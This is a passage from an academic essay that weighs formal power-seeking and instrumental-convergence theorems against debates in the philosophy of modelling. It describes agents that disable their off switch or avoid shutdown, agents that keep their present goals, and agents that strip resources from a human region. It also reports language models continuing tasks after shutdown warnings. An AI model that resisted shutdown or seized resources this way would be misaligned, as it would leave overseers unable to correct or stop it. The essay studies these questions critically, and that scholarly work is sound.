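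Others have made the stronger claim. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, report a 2015 argument that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless someone explicitly programs it to preserve itself. Boudry (2026) takes up a similar theme in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, observing that many science-fiction nightmares involve AIs with a humanlike drive to survive. Someone who agrees that real systems don't fear death can still expect some of them to avoid shutdown.

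The theorems are a good reason to abandon the claim from 2015. Their agents have a reward function and a way of choosing, but nothing that resembles fear or a will to live. For most reward functions, the best long-run policy still avoids shutdown. However, it isn't clear that anyone needed a theorem to see this.

### What the theorem added to the coffee argument

Years before the theorems, Omohundro argued that self-protection would help an AI achieve almost any goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues credit Russell with the short version of this argument, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

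In the Facebook discussion, Russell turned the remark into a small MDP. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a human might switch it off first, and it has a button that disables the human. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human will switch the robot off with probability q. Leaving the human alone is worth 1 − q and pressing the button is worth 1, so the robot presses it whenever q is above 0. This assumes that pressing the button doesn't reduce the reward. If pressing it delays the coffee by one step, pressing is worth only γ, and the robot does it only if q is above 1 − γ, which is 1% when γ = 0.99.

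One example is enough to refute a claim of impossibility. Russell's robot already refutes the claim that a machine needs a survival instinct to have a reason to disable its off switch, so the theorem of Turner and colleagues adds little here.

The theorems contribute more against a different claim, that the incentive appears only in peculiar examples. Zador objected that Russell had assumed that disabling the human was the best plan. He said that people might retaliate, and that a robot strong enough to ignore them could protect itself in countless other ways, such as putting a force field around its switch. He compared the plan to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is correct but hardly the natural answer. Russell replied that he had only described the best plan in the MDP he had defined, and that a robot nobody could switch off was also something to avoid.

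Corollary 6.14 supports Russell's side of this exchange in one respect. It compares shutdown with everything else the agent could do in the long run, so the attack on the human and the force field count together. It also covers every arrangement of the rewards, not just one that Russell chose. Under its conditions, the reward functions that favour shutdown never form a majority of an orbit. But the corollary doesn't establish which way of staying on is best, so Zador may still be right that attacking people is rarely the best way.

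LeCun's point about the delivered coffee also shows a difference between Russell's robot and the agents in Corollary 6.14. In Russell's MDP, a robot that has delivered its coffee has nothing left to gain and becomes indifferent to shutdown. The agents in the corollary collect rewards forever, so they never reach this point. A language model with a single task to finish is more like Russell's robot. In the DeepMind tests, the models always allowed shutdown when it came after the task.

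LeCun also argued that subgoals are much weaker drives than built-in objectives. He asked how else one could explain why orangutans, which are intelligent but not social, don't try to dominate others. Neither model can test this argument, because an optimal agent by definition gives a means exactly as much weight as its contribution to the goal deserves. A trained network might give it less.

By the end, the participants mostly disagreed about designers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing badly chosen objectives, while Russell was not willing to take the remaining risk. The theorem can't settle this because its count of reward functions is not a probability, and designers need only one good reward function, not a majority. TurnTrout thinks the participants should have debated how likely it is that power-seeking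 is optimal, or that agents learn it, given a particular environment and the participants' beliefs about the agent's objective. He also credits LeCun and Zador with a good question: if we choose the objective, why must it reward power-seeking?

### Is the tendency limited to perfect maximisers?

Even if trained systems always fall short of the optimum, they could still have the tendency that a theorem about optimal policies describes.

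Turner and Tadepalli's work refutes this inference. Their Boltzmann-rational Pac-Man sometimes picks a worse ending over a better one, but it favours survival under four of the six utility functions, just as the perfect maximiser does. Again, one such case would have been enough for a refutation, but the general theorem also identifies the assumption that can replace optimality.

What it refutes depends on what we mean by the tendency. If we mean only that survival is a more common outcome than death, a procedure that picks endings at random has the tendency too. If we mean that an agent stays alive for the sake of its goal, only the Boltzmann-rational agent is relevant. Neither example shows that imperfect agents usually have the tendency, since a quantiliser with a strong enough built-in preference for death doesn't. Someone may still reasonably think that a particular network's imperfections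 make it safe, but they need evidence about those imperfections.

Another of Grüne-Yanoff's examples suggests a further use for the theorem. The psychiatrist George Ainslie thought that people discount the future hyperbolically, which makes imminent rewards disproportionately tempting. But most addicts eventually overcome their addiction, which seemed to count against his idea. Ainslie used a model to show that hyperbolic discounters can overcome addiction if they predict their own later choices and let the predictions influence what they do now.

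Similarly, an AI agent's good behaviour doesn't rule out a pull towards power. The weak learner in Montezuma's Revenge, which stays in the first room because it explores too poorly to leave, shows this even if it doesn't resemble a coding agent.

### Must every capable agent seek power?

Some people who worry about AI make the opposite claim, that having goals necessarily gives an agent a reason to survive. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton says that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise that it "needs to survive in order to achieve the goals we gave it". Russell had earlier said that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve its own existence. Bostrom was more careful, and in the passage that Thorstad quotes he calls such means only "likely to be pursued".

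The theorems contain counterexamples to the universal version. A Pac-Man that values the ghost most does best by dying at once. In the detour example, the best policy usually passes up the state with more POWER. A procedure that picks death for every value of its parameter doesn't seek power either, but it is a weak counterexample to Hinton's claim because he was talking about intelligent agents.

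Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an agent that leaves its off switch alone and is more useful than one whose goal is to die. A robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, which bypasses the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure whether the action is good for her.

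Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth 10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If the human knows which it is, and will allow the action if it would help her and stop it if it would harm her, waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10, or 6. The robot therefore does best to wait, and it has a reason to keep the off switch working because the human's decision carries information about what she wants.

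Waiting can be better even if the human sometimes makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 − 10e. That is more than the 2 from acting at once as long as she errs less than 40% of the time. But this advantage depends on the robot being uncertain about the action's value. If it is certain that the action is worth 10, acting at once is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10 × (1 − e), so any chance of a mistake makes it better to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not show the child an off switch.

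The result also depends on how the robot regards the human. If it believed that she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth 1, and the robot would act at once. In an ordinary MDP, uncertainty about the reward makes no difference, because an agent can replace the range of possible rewards with their average. This holds only if the agent can't learn more about its reward. The robot in the off-switch game can learn more, so the game doesn't contradict the theorems, which describe agents that optimise a known reward function.

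Hinton's argument works for an agent with a fixed goal that it can't achieve while switched off. It doesn't work for every intelligent agent, since the robot in this game is rational, can plan, and has a positive reason to let someone switch it off. The game doesn't show whether training can produce such a robot because, like the theorems, it covers what follows from an agent's objective and beliefs but not how the agent acquired them.

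### Where does the learning come from?

The philosopher Roberto Fumagalli doubts that anyone learns about real things from minimal models. If a model resembles nothing real, its defenders have to explain which of its features could teach us anything. He argues that when people seem to learn from such a model, they have added information about the real target. This seems true of Schelling's checkerboard, which would hardly have changed anyone's mind about cities if people had known nothing about how residents feel about being outnumbered.

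Grüne-Yanoff accepts that we learn from a model only in combination with what we already know. He writes that a being with unlimited reasoning ability would have no use for minimal models, because it would already see everything its beliefs imply. But he thinks the same is true of models that do represent their targets. We need both kinds because we are bad at working out what our beliefs imply.

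The theorems support his view on this. Even people who know all the definitions can learn something by working through the cases. Thorstad, for example, misjudged what one proposition implies about an environment of only eight states, and counting a single orbit was enough to reveal the mistake.

How much Fumagalli's objection matters depends on the claim being tested. "Every agent with a goal will preserve itself" covers agents in MDPs, so one such agent that has a goal and doesn't preserve itself is enough to refute it, without any information about neural networks. "No trained network will preserve itself unless someone builds in a drive" covers only trained networks. To use the theorems against this second claim, we have to add that training can produce networks that pursue goals well enough for the theorems to apply. This is the extra information Fumagalli has in mind, and researchers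 dispute it.

Fumagalli, in *Minimal Models, Minimal Results*, accepts that people may learn what is possible from highly idealised models, including ones that leave out known causes. He recommends giving up the strictest definitions of a minimal model. One way to do so is to bring back similarity between the model and the real system. Sjölin Wirling, in *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models*, proposes treating a model as a relevantly similar counterpart of a real system, so that what happens in the model is evidence of what could happen in the system. On that view, too, the theorems are more informative about game-playing agents than about chatbots.

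Casini thinks such models can teach us more than Grüne-Yanoff allows. His main examples are simulations of financial markets, including one by Thomas Lux and Michele Marchesi. Some of its traders buy when a price falls below the asset's underlying value, others follow the mood of the market, and traders switch between the groups partly according to which strategy is more profitable. The underlying value changes at random, without sudden shocks. The price still alternates between calm and turbulent periods, as real prices do, and the turbulence begins when the share of mood-followers passes a critical level. Casini argues that such a model can help explain real markets even though it isolates no real factor, provided its results hold outside the model.

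This defense of the theorems requires a well-established pattern for them to explain, comparable to the turbulence in prices. Shutdown experiments have not yet revealed one. Resistance to shutdown varies enormously with the wording of the instructions, and a few AI models account for much of the recorded rule-breaking.

### Possible in which sense?

Part of the dispute is about what "possible" means. In 2021, Grüne-Yanoff and Philippe Verreault-Julien distinguished explanations that are possible for all we know from those that are objectively possible, meaning that the world allows them. As far as a driver knows, the bridge ahead may be open, but if it collapsed an hour ago, she can't cross it. Possibility in a model is a third sense. An engineer could draw up plans for a bridge that no available material would support.

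Grüne-Yanoff's 2013 paper is mostly about what is possible for all we know. He and his co-authors later argued that minimal models can also support claims about what is objectively possible. Fumagalli denies that they can do this by themselves.

The theorems prove that an agent in a model can have reason to avoid shutdown without any drive to survive. They also remove one argument that real systems could never be like this, so it remains possible for all we know. But they don't prove that it is objectively possible for a trained network. In Sjölin Wirling's example from physics, showing that faster-than-light travel involves no contradiction doesn't refute a physicist who says that the laws of nature forbid it. Likewise, a result about optimal agents in an MDP doesn't refute someone who says that gradient descent never produces agents of that kind.

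A real case can show that something is possible, because it has happened. The coin-collecting networks of Carissa Cullen and colleagues learned to prolong their games, which shows that training can produce this behaviour in small networks in a grid. The language models that carried on with their maths problems after a shutdown warning are fairly good evidence that it can arise in larger systems, at least while a task is unfinished. We don't yet know whether ordinary training can also give a language model a lasting tendency to preserve itself, whatever its instructions. Only further work on trained models can answer that.

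## What follows if different models give similar results?

Researchers have derived some form of instrumental convergence in at least six formal models. The models differ in their agents, goals and definitions of power, yet in most of them agents tend to keep their options open or gather resources. This agreement may be weaker evidence than matching accounts from six witnesses.

The biologist Richard Levins defended a version of this inference in 1966. Every model of a population makes false simplifications, but if models with different simplifications lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one of them. In Levins's words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The philosopher William Wimsatt later extended the idea to measurements and experiments. The most famous example is Avogadro's constant, the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance.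 Physicists measured it in several unrelated ways and got matching values, which would be a remarkable coincidence if molecules didn't exist. *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2010) applies Wimsatt's account to economic theory.

The inference depends on the methods' errors being independent. Suppose each of three methods has a one in five chance of producing a false result. All three will be wrong together one time in 125 if their errors are independent, but this could happen as often as one time in five if the errors have a common source.

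Economists rarely have independent models. They usually take one model, change an assumption or two, and see whether the result still follows. Kuorikoski and colleagues call this a "degenerate" form of what Wimsatt had in mind, but they think it still teaches us which assumptions a result depends on.

### Which assumptions carry the result?

Kuorikoski and colleagues sort a model's assumptions into three kinds. Substantial assumptions describe the causes the modeller wants to study. Galilean assumptions leave out other causes, as Galileo's smooth plane left out friction. Modellers make tractability assumptions only because they couldn't solve the mathematics without them.

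Their main example is Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry gathers in one place. It has two identical regions, with farm workers who can't move and factory workers who can. Factories save money by producing on a large scale, and shipping their goods costs money. Krugman found that industry concentrates in one region when the savings from scale are large, firms have a lot of market power and shipping is cheap. To avoid modelling a transport industry, he assumed that part of every shipment melts away on the journey, like an iceberg.

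In 2002 Gianmarco Ottaviano and colleagues replaced the assumption that goods melt in transit with ordinary shipping costs, changed the formula for consumers' preferences, and got the main results again. The new assumptions were no more realistic than the old ones, but they were unrealistic in a different way. Getting the same results from both sets made it more likely that the results came from the true assumption they share, that shipping costs money.

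A further change did alter the result. Krugman's model assumes that farm goods cost nothing to ship. If they are expensive to ship, industry can stay spread out even where the original model predicts concentration. Economists concluded that the cost of shipping farm goods also affects where industry settles, and that the model had left this cause out. So when a result doesn't survive a change to the model, it may have been an artefact of a convenient assumption, or the assumption may have hidden a real cause.

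Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind on the power-seeking theorems, so the test below applies the method beyond anything its authors claim. Three of the six models are already familiar: the optimal-policy theorems, the retargetability theorem, and Krakovna and Kramar's result about goals that fit an agent's training. The other three need explanation.

### An agent that gathers resources

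The earliest of the six is in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), which splits the universe into regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. The resources determine which actions are possible, and actions can use up resources or produce more. The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region, adds these up, and follows whichever strategy gives the highest total.

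An agent is *indifferent* to a region if the region's state doesn't affect the agent's utility. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for a region that gives back the resources it uses and at some point yields extra ones. Building solar panels is a rough example, since it uses energy that the panels later replace.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent loses nothing by taking a cheap lunch in a region to which it is indifferent, as long as the plan needs only resources that the rest of its strategy leaves free. If the extra resources would improve some other region, every best strategy extracts resources from the indifferent one. A third theorem covers agents that do care about the region. They extract resources from it too if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most they could lose there. (Thorstad presents the agent as adding up utility over time, but in the original only the final state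 counts.)

They illustrate this with a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of bits. As Thorstad describes it, a 1 is a usable bit, a 0 is a spent one and an X is a ruined one. Turning a 1 into an X releases a unit of energy, and turning a 0 into a 1 uses a unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible but gives some regions more weight than others. Suppose the region where humans live and one other region each have six 1s and four 0s. If the agent gives the human region a weight of 0.5 and the other a weight of 1, it ruins four bits in the human region to repair four in the other, losing 2 in weighted value and gaining 4. If the human region has a weight of 2 instead, the agent ruins four bits in the other region to repair four in the human one.

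The weights come from outside the model, and Thorstad points out that designers could presumably give the human region a high weight. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this wouldn't be enough, because the agent would push the region to an extreme and human preferences are complicated. Thorstad replies that their theorems don't support this further claim.

The theorems apply to one goal at a time and involve no permutations or probabilities. They therefore show what an indifferent agent does with our resources, but give no reason to expect agents to be indifferent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also use the model to answer people who expect intelligent agents to cooperate with us. Their agent trades, but only while trade brings in more than taking the resources by force.

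### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, Sia, if we knew nothing about what it wanted. Gallow represents Sia's desires as a number for each way the world might turn out, and Sia chooses the act with the highest expected value. Gallow draws each number independently, from distributions that have the same mean and are symmetric around it.

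In the theorems of Turner and colleagues, a state gives the same reward however the agent reached it. Gallow counts two worlds as different if Sia made different choices in them, so Sia can care about how it reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. An agent that loves calculating the digits of pi might prefer not to stop to seize everyone's atoms, even if doing so would let it calculate more digits later.

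Gallow finds no convergence when Sia faces a single choice between two acts. Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, because flipping any set of desires around their mean reverses the preference and gives an equally likely set.

Biases appear when there are more than two possibilities. Suppose Sia is offered five prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. If the values of the prizes are independent draws from the same distribution, the first is the best of the five with probability 1/5. Sia therefore waits on the first day with probability 4/5, although it is just as likely to prefer the first prize to the second as the reverse. The retargetability theorem gives the same four-to-one odds for four swaps.

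The same reasoning gives Sia a bias towards keeping its present desires. Suppose it will later choose between two prizes, but could first adopt new desires that are certain to make it take one of them. Keeping its desires leaves it with the better of two worlds, while changing them leaves it with only one. If the values are again draws from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times in three. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.)

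When desires follow a normal distribution, the bias that remains in Gallow's analysis is towards acts that leave less to chance. The expected value of an uncertain act is an average over many possible worlds, so it is usually neither very high nor very low, and the act is seldom the best of several.

None of these is a bias towards survival. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it survives a round, it gets the same choice again. Sia is more likely to play, because playing may lead to many further choices. Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or technology either, and concludes that the biases at best weakly support the prediction of catastrophe. A bias can also make an act more likely without making it likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion may favour round ones, but they are still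 unlikely to pick 500,000,000.

### Power as a range of lotteries

The philosopher Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* models an agent that moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events to one of at least three final outcomes. At each point, the agent can bring about some set of *lotteries*, each assigning a probability to every outcome. The agent has more power if this set is wider.

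Tarsney makes "wider" precise in four ways. In the simplest version, one position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery that the other offers, and at least one more. A stricter version requires the smaller set of lotteries to lie inside the larger one, away from its edges, as when extra money would improve an agent's chances whatever it wanted. The other two versions let us relabel the outcomes before comparing the sets.

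In Tarsney's model, the agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is random. Tarsney requires the distribution of utility functions to be symmetric, meaning that swapping the utilities of two outcomes never makes a function more or less likely. The distribution must also not rule out any function in advance, and must give no probability to complete indifference. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't assume that the utilities are independent.

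Under these conditions, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the position with more power in the simplest sense. If the position is better in the stricter sense, the agent chooses it with probability 1 and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. When the sets match only after relabelling, the agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set, and strictly more likely if the relabelled smaller set lies inside it.

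But often neither position has more power in any of these senses, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions could predict which one a random agent will choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. On the first branch, the agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other nine with probability 1/9 each. On the second, it can favour any one outcome, which then has probability 1/4 while the rest have 1/12 each. An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 has an expected value of 1 on the first branch and 11/12 on the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 has an expected value of 1/9 on the first branch and 1/4 on the second. We can't predict which branch a random agent will take unless we know whether such agents tend to value most outcomes or only a few.

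Gallow's assumptions would settle this case. Compared with an even lottery over all ten outcomes, ruling out the worst raises expected utility by a ninth of the gap between the average and the worst, while favouring the best raises it by a sixth of the gap between the best and the average. If utilities are symmetric around a common mean, either gap is equally likely to be the larger. Because a sixth is more than a ninth, this extra assumption about goals leads to the prediction that the agent will favour an outcome more often than it rules one out.

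The two philosophers also differ about survival, because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney supposes that a surviving agent could do nothing, and so bring about the same lottery as its destruction would. Survival then offers every lottery that destruction does, and usually more. On Gallow's description, a world in which Sia sits idle differs from a world without Sia, and Sia may prefer the second. The two sets of lotteries then match only after the outcomes are relabelled, and Tarsney's results would show only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose survival as destruction.

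Tarsney thinks convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Nearly every agent would find such power attractive. He thinks convergence may be relatively uninformative in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

### The six results compared

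| Model | Agent | Possible goals | How goals are weighted | What counts as power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Follows the best strategy | Utilities of regions' final states, added together | No weighting: each goal is taken separately | Resources | The agent extracts resources from regions it is indifferent to, if they help elsewhere |
| Turner and colleagues | Follows an optimal policy | Reward functions over states | Every member of an orbit counts once | POWER, the average best value attainable | For most reward functions, agents that maximise average reward avoid shutdown |
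| Turner and Tadepalli | Any retargetable procedure | Any parameter we can permute | Every member of an orbit counts once | Choosing from the larger set of outcomes | With n suitable permutations, the larger set wins by at least n to one |
| Krakovna and Kramar | Chooses optimally for a learned goal | Non-negative reward functions that fit the training record | All equally likely | Avoiding shutdown in a new situation | Probability of at least n/(n + 1), ignoring ties |
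| Gallow | Maximises expected utility | Desires over worlds, including the agent's own choices | Independent draws, symmetric around one mean | No single measure | Biases towards later choices, present desires and less chance |
| Tarsney | Maximises expected utility | Utilities of final outcomes | Any symmetric distribution that rules nothing out | A wider set of lotteries | Random agents tend to choose more power, where positions can be ranked |

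Five of the six agents choose perfectly, so their agreement can't show that perfect choice is unnecessary. Only the retargetability theorem supports that claim, but a general proof is better than many examples. Kuorikoski and colleagues describe a model that assumes one quantity rises linearly with another. If the same result follows whenever the first quantity rises with the second, the assumption of linearity was never needed. Turner and Tadepalli did the same for optimality by replacing it with a weaker condition that maximisers, minimisers and many clumsier procedures meet.

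The comparison also shows that the tendency doesn't depend on rewards that add up over time, since Gallow's and Tarsney's agents value only how things turn out. If no reward is negative, agents tend to avoid shutdown whether the off state is rewarded once or at every step, but the strength of that tendency differs enormously between the two rules.

The even treatment of goals varies little across the models. Every result in the table about how many goals favour power, or how probable it is that an agent will seek it, assumes that we have no reason to expect one arrangement of values over another. This assumption takes different but closely related forms. Drawing from a symmetric distribution of the kind Tarsney uses amounts to picking an orbit and then drawing one of its members with equal chances, so a tendency that holds in every orbit also holds for every symmetric distribution, ignoring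 ties. For single choices, Gallow uses a different symmetry, between a set of desires and its mirror image, but it also expresses complete ignorance of what the agent wants. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make no such assumption, and their theorems don't establish how common power-seeking goals are.

This looks like a Galilean assumption, one that keeps the designers' influence out of the model. If it is, we should be able to relax it a little without losing the result. The earlier calculation for unequal chances shows how far we can relax it. With two swaps, avoiding shutdown is sure to remain at least as likely as shutdown only if training is at least half as likely to produce each swapped goal as the original. With a million swaps, the result could hold under a far larger bias toward the original goal. So the result depends heavily on the assumption when there are few swaps. When the result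 fails, we learn, as economists did from the cost of shipping farm goods, that the model left out a real cause, which here is whatever makes some goals more likely than others.

### One shutdown state or many?

The theorems usually represent shutdown as a single state. Thorstad replaces that state with Dreamland, a closed network of harmless states. The original theorem then favours going to Dreamland at every discount rate, because a large enough network contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the rooms.

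A network of three states is enough to beat going left or going right, provided the agent can stay in any state as well as move between them. One state stands in for the corridor and the other two for rooms C and D. With four states, most reward functions make an agent that cares about average reward at least as well off in Dreamland as in all the rooms together.

Defenders of the theorems then face Thorstad's dilemma. They can either accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, which makes resistance to shutdown easy to fix, or treat Dreamland's states as too similar to count separately, which means no longer counting states equally, as the original result does.

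The first option is hard to believe, because adding a Dreamland with any number of states to a warehouse wouldn't change a trained delivery robot's goals. A defender of the theorems should choose the second option and explain which differences between states matter.

Part of the explanation is how much control the agent has over the outcome. A machine that has been off for a year might be in a storeroom, a museum or a scrapyard, but it doesn't choose which. Suppose an agent can settle in any of three rooms or shut down, and the values of these four outcomes are independent draws from one symmetric distribution. Shutdown is best one time in four. If shutdown is instead split into a hundred states, with independent values from the same distribution, and chance picks the state, its expected value is the average of a hundred draws. That average is nearly always near the middle of the distribution,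 so shutdown is best only about one time in eight. (Gallow proves that the chance can't fall below one in eight when there are four acts.) Describing shutdown in more detail therefore doesn't turn it into Dreamland unless the agent can choose among the details.

But an agent that is still running can also choose among details that hardly matter, such as the exact spot where a robot stands or how a program spaces its output. Turner and Tadepalli guess that immediate death is best for Pac-Man under only one reward function in a million, but this depends on giving separate values to a huge number of final screens. If the states of Dreamland are too alike to count separately, so are many of those screens.

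The best reply is to count the features that goals depend on, rather than states. Turner and Tadepalli do this in one of their proofs about Montezuma's Revenge, where the rewards depend on which items the agent holds. Suppose Pac-Man can end with a cherry, with an apple, or in a Dreamland of a hundred states, and wants exactly one outcome. If we count states, two of the 102 possible goals lead to fruit, but if we count Dreamland as one kind of outcome, two of three do. Most useful goals concern things outside the machine, like finished code or delivered parcels, and none of Dreamland's states contain these.

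This reply restores the result, but we can no longer get the count from the structure of the environment alone, because we have to know which features trained agents come to care about. The number of swaps also shrinks from perhaps a million to a handful, which weakens the protection against bias in training.

### Are the models independent witnesses?

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober raised the standard objection to robustness analysis in 1993. If we knew that one of several models was true, a result they all shared would have to be true. But usually we know that all of them are false, or we can't tell whether any is true. In that case, their agreement may only reflect something the models have in common.

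Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that a model can be false in some parts and true in others. Krugman's model falsely assumes that goods melt in transit, but it is right that shipping costs money. If we learn that a result comes from the assumptions we trust most, we should become more confident in it. They concede that this works only if those assumptions already deserve some trust. If the assumptions had no empirical merit, robustness would be only a similarity between abstract objects.

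This reply raises a problem for the power-seeking theorems, because the comparison shows that their forecasts depend on treating goals evenly, and that assumption has much less support than the other two. We have good reason to think that a system can reach more outcomes while it is running, and fairly good reason to think that different training rewards lead to different behaviour. Anyone who assumed that the forecasts rested mainly on the shape of the environment should trust them less after seeing the table.

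Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, answer two further objections that Odenbaugh and Alexandrova published in 2011. The first is that a robust theorem can't specify a causal mechanism. This objection fits retargetability rather well, since retargetability describes how a procedure behaves across many parameters, not what causes any single agent's behavior. The second is that models are rarely independent in the way robustness analysis requires.

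Four of the six models agree partly because they are related. Turner and Tadepalli extended the work of Turner and colleagues, and Krakovna and Kramar used Turner and Tadepalli's theorem in their own proof. Tarsney names the paper by Turner and colleagues as the closest precedent for his positive results. Gallow's model differs more from the others in how it describes outcomes, and it yields less of what Bostrom and Omohundro predicted.

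In their 2010 paper, Kuorikoski and colleagues had already argued that whole models don't need to be independent. Their test is whether the convenient assumptions that replace one another could mislead us in the same way. Melting goods and ordinary shipping costs are both false assumptions, but an economist has no reason to expect the same error from each. A maximiser and an agent that chooses partly at random also pass this test, because they differ from real networks in different ways. An orbit count, a uniform draw and a symmetric distribution fail it, because we know in advance that all three leave out the designers, the data and the biases of gradient descent.

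Many evolutionary models implied that selection between groups has no effect. Their agreement looked impressive until Wimsatt argued that it came from a hidden assumption they all shared. The assumption shared by the power-seeking theorems is explicit, which makes it easier to test.

Wimsatt's independent routes can also include experiments, which don't need to rely on a theorem's distribution of goals. For example, small networks learned to prolong their games when extra time brought more coins, but this supports only the claim that an agent may stay on for the sake of a goal. To test the even treatment of goals in a similar way, researchers would have to measure what many separately trained networks come to pursue.
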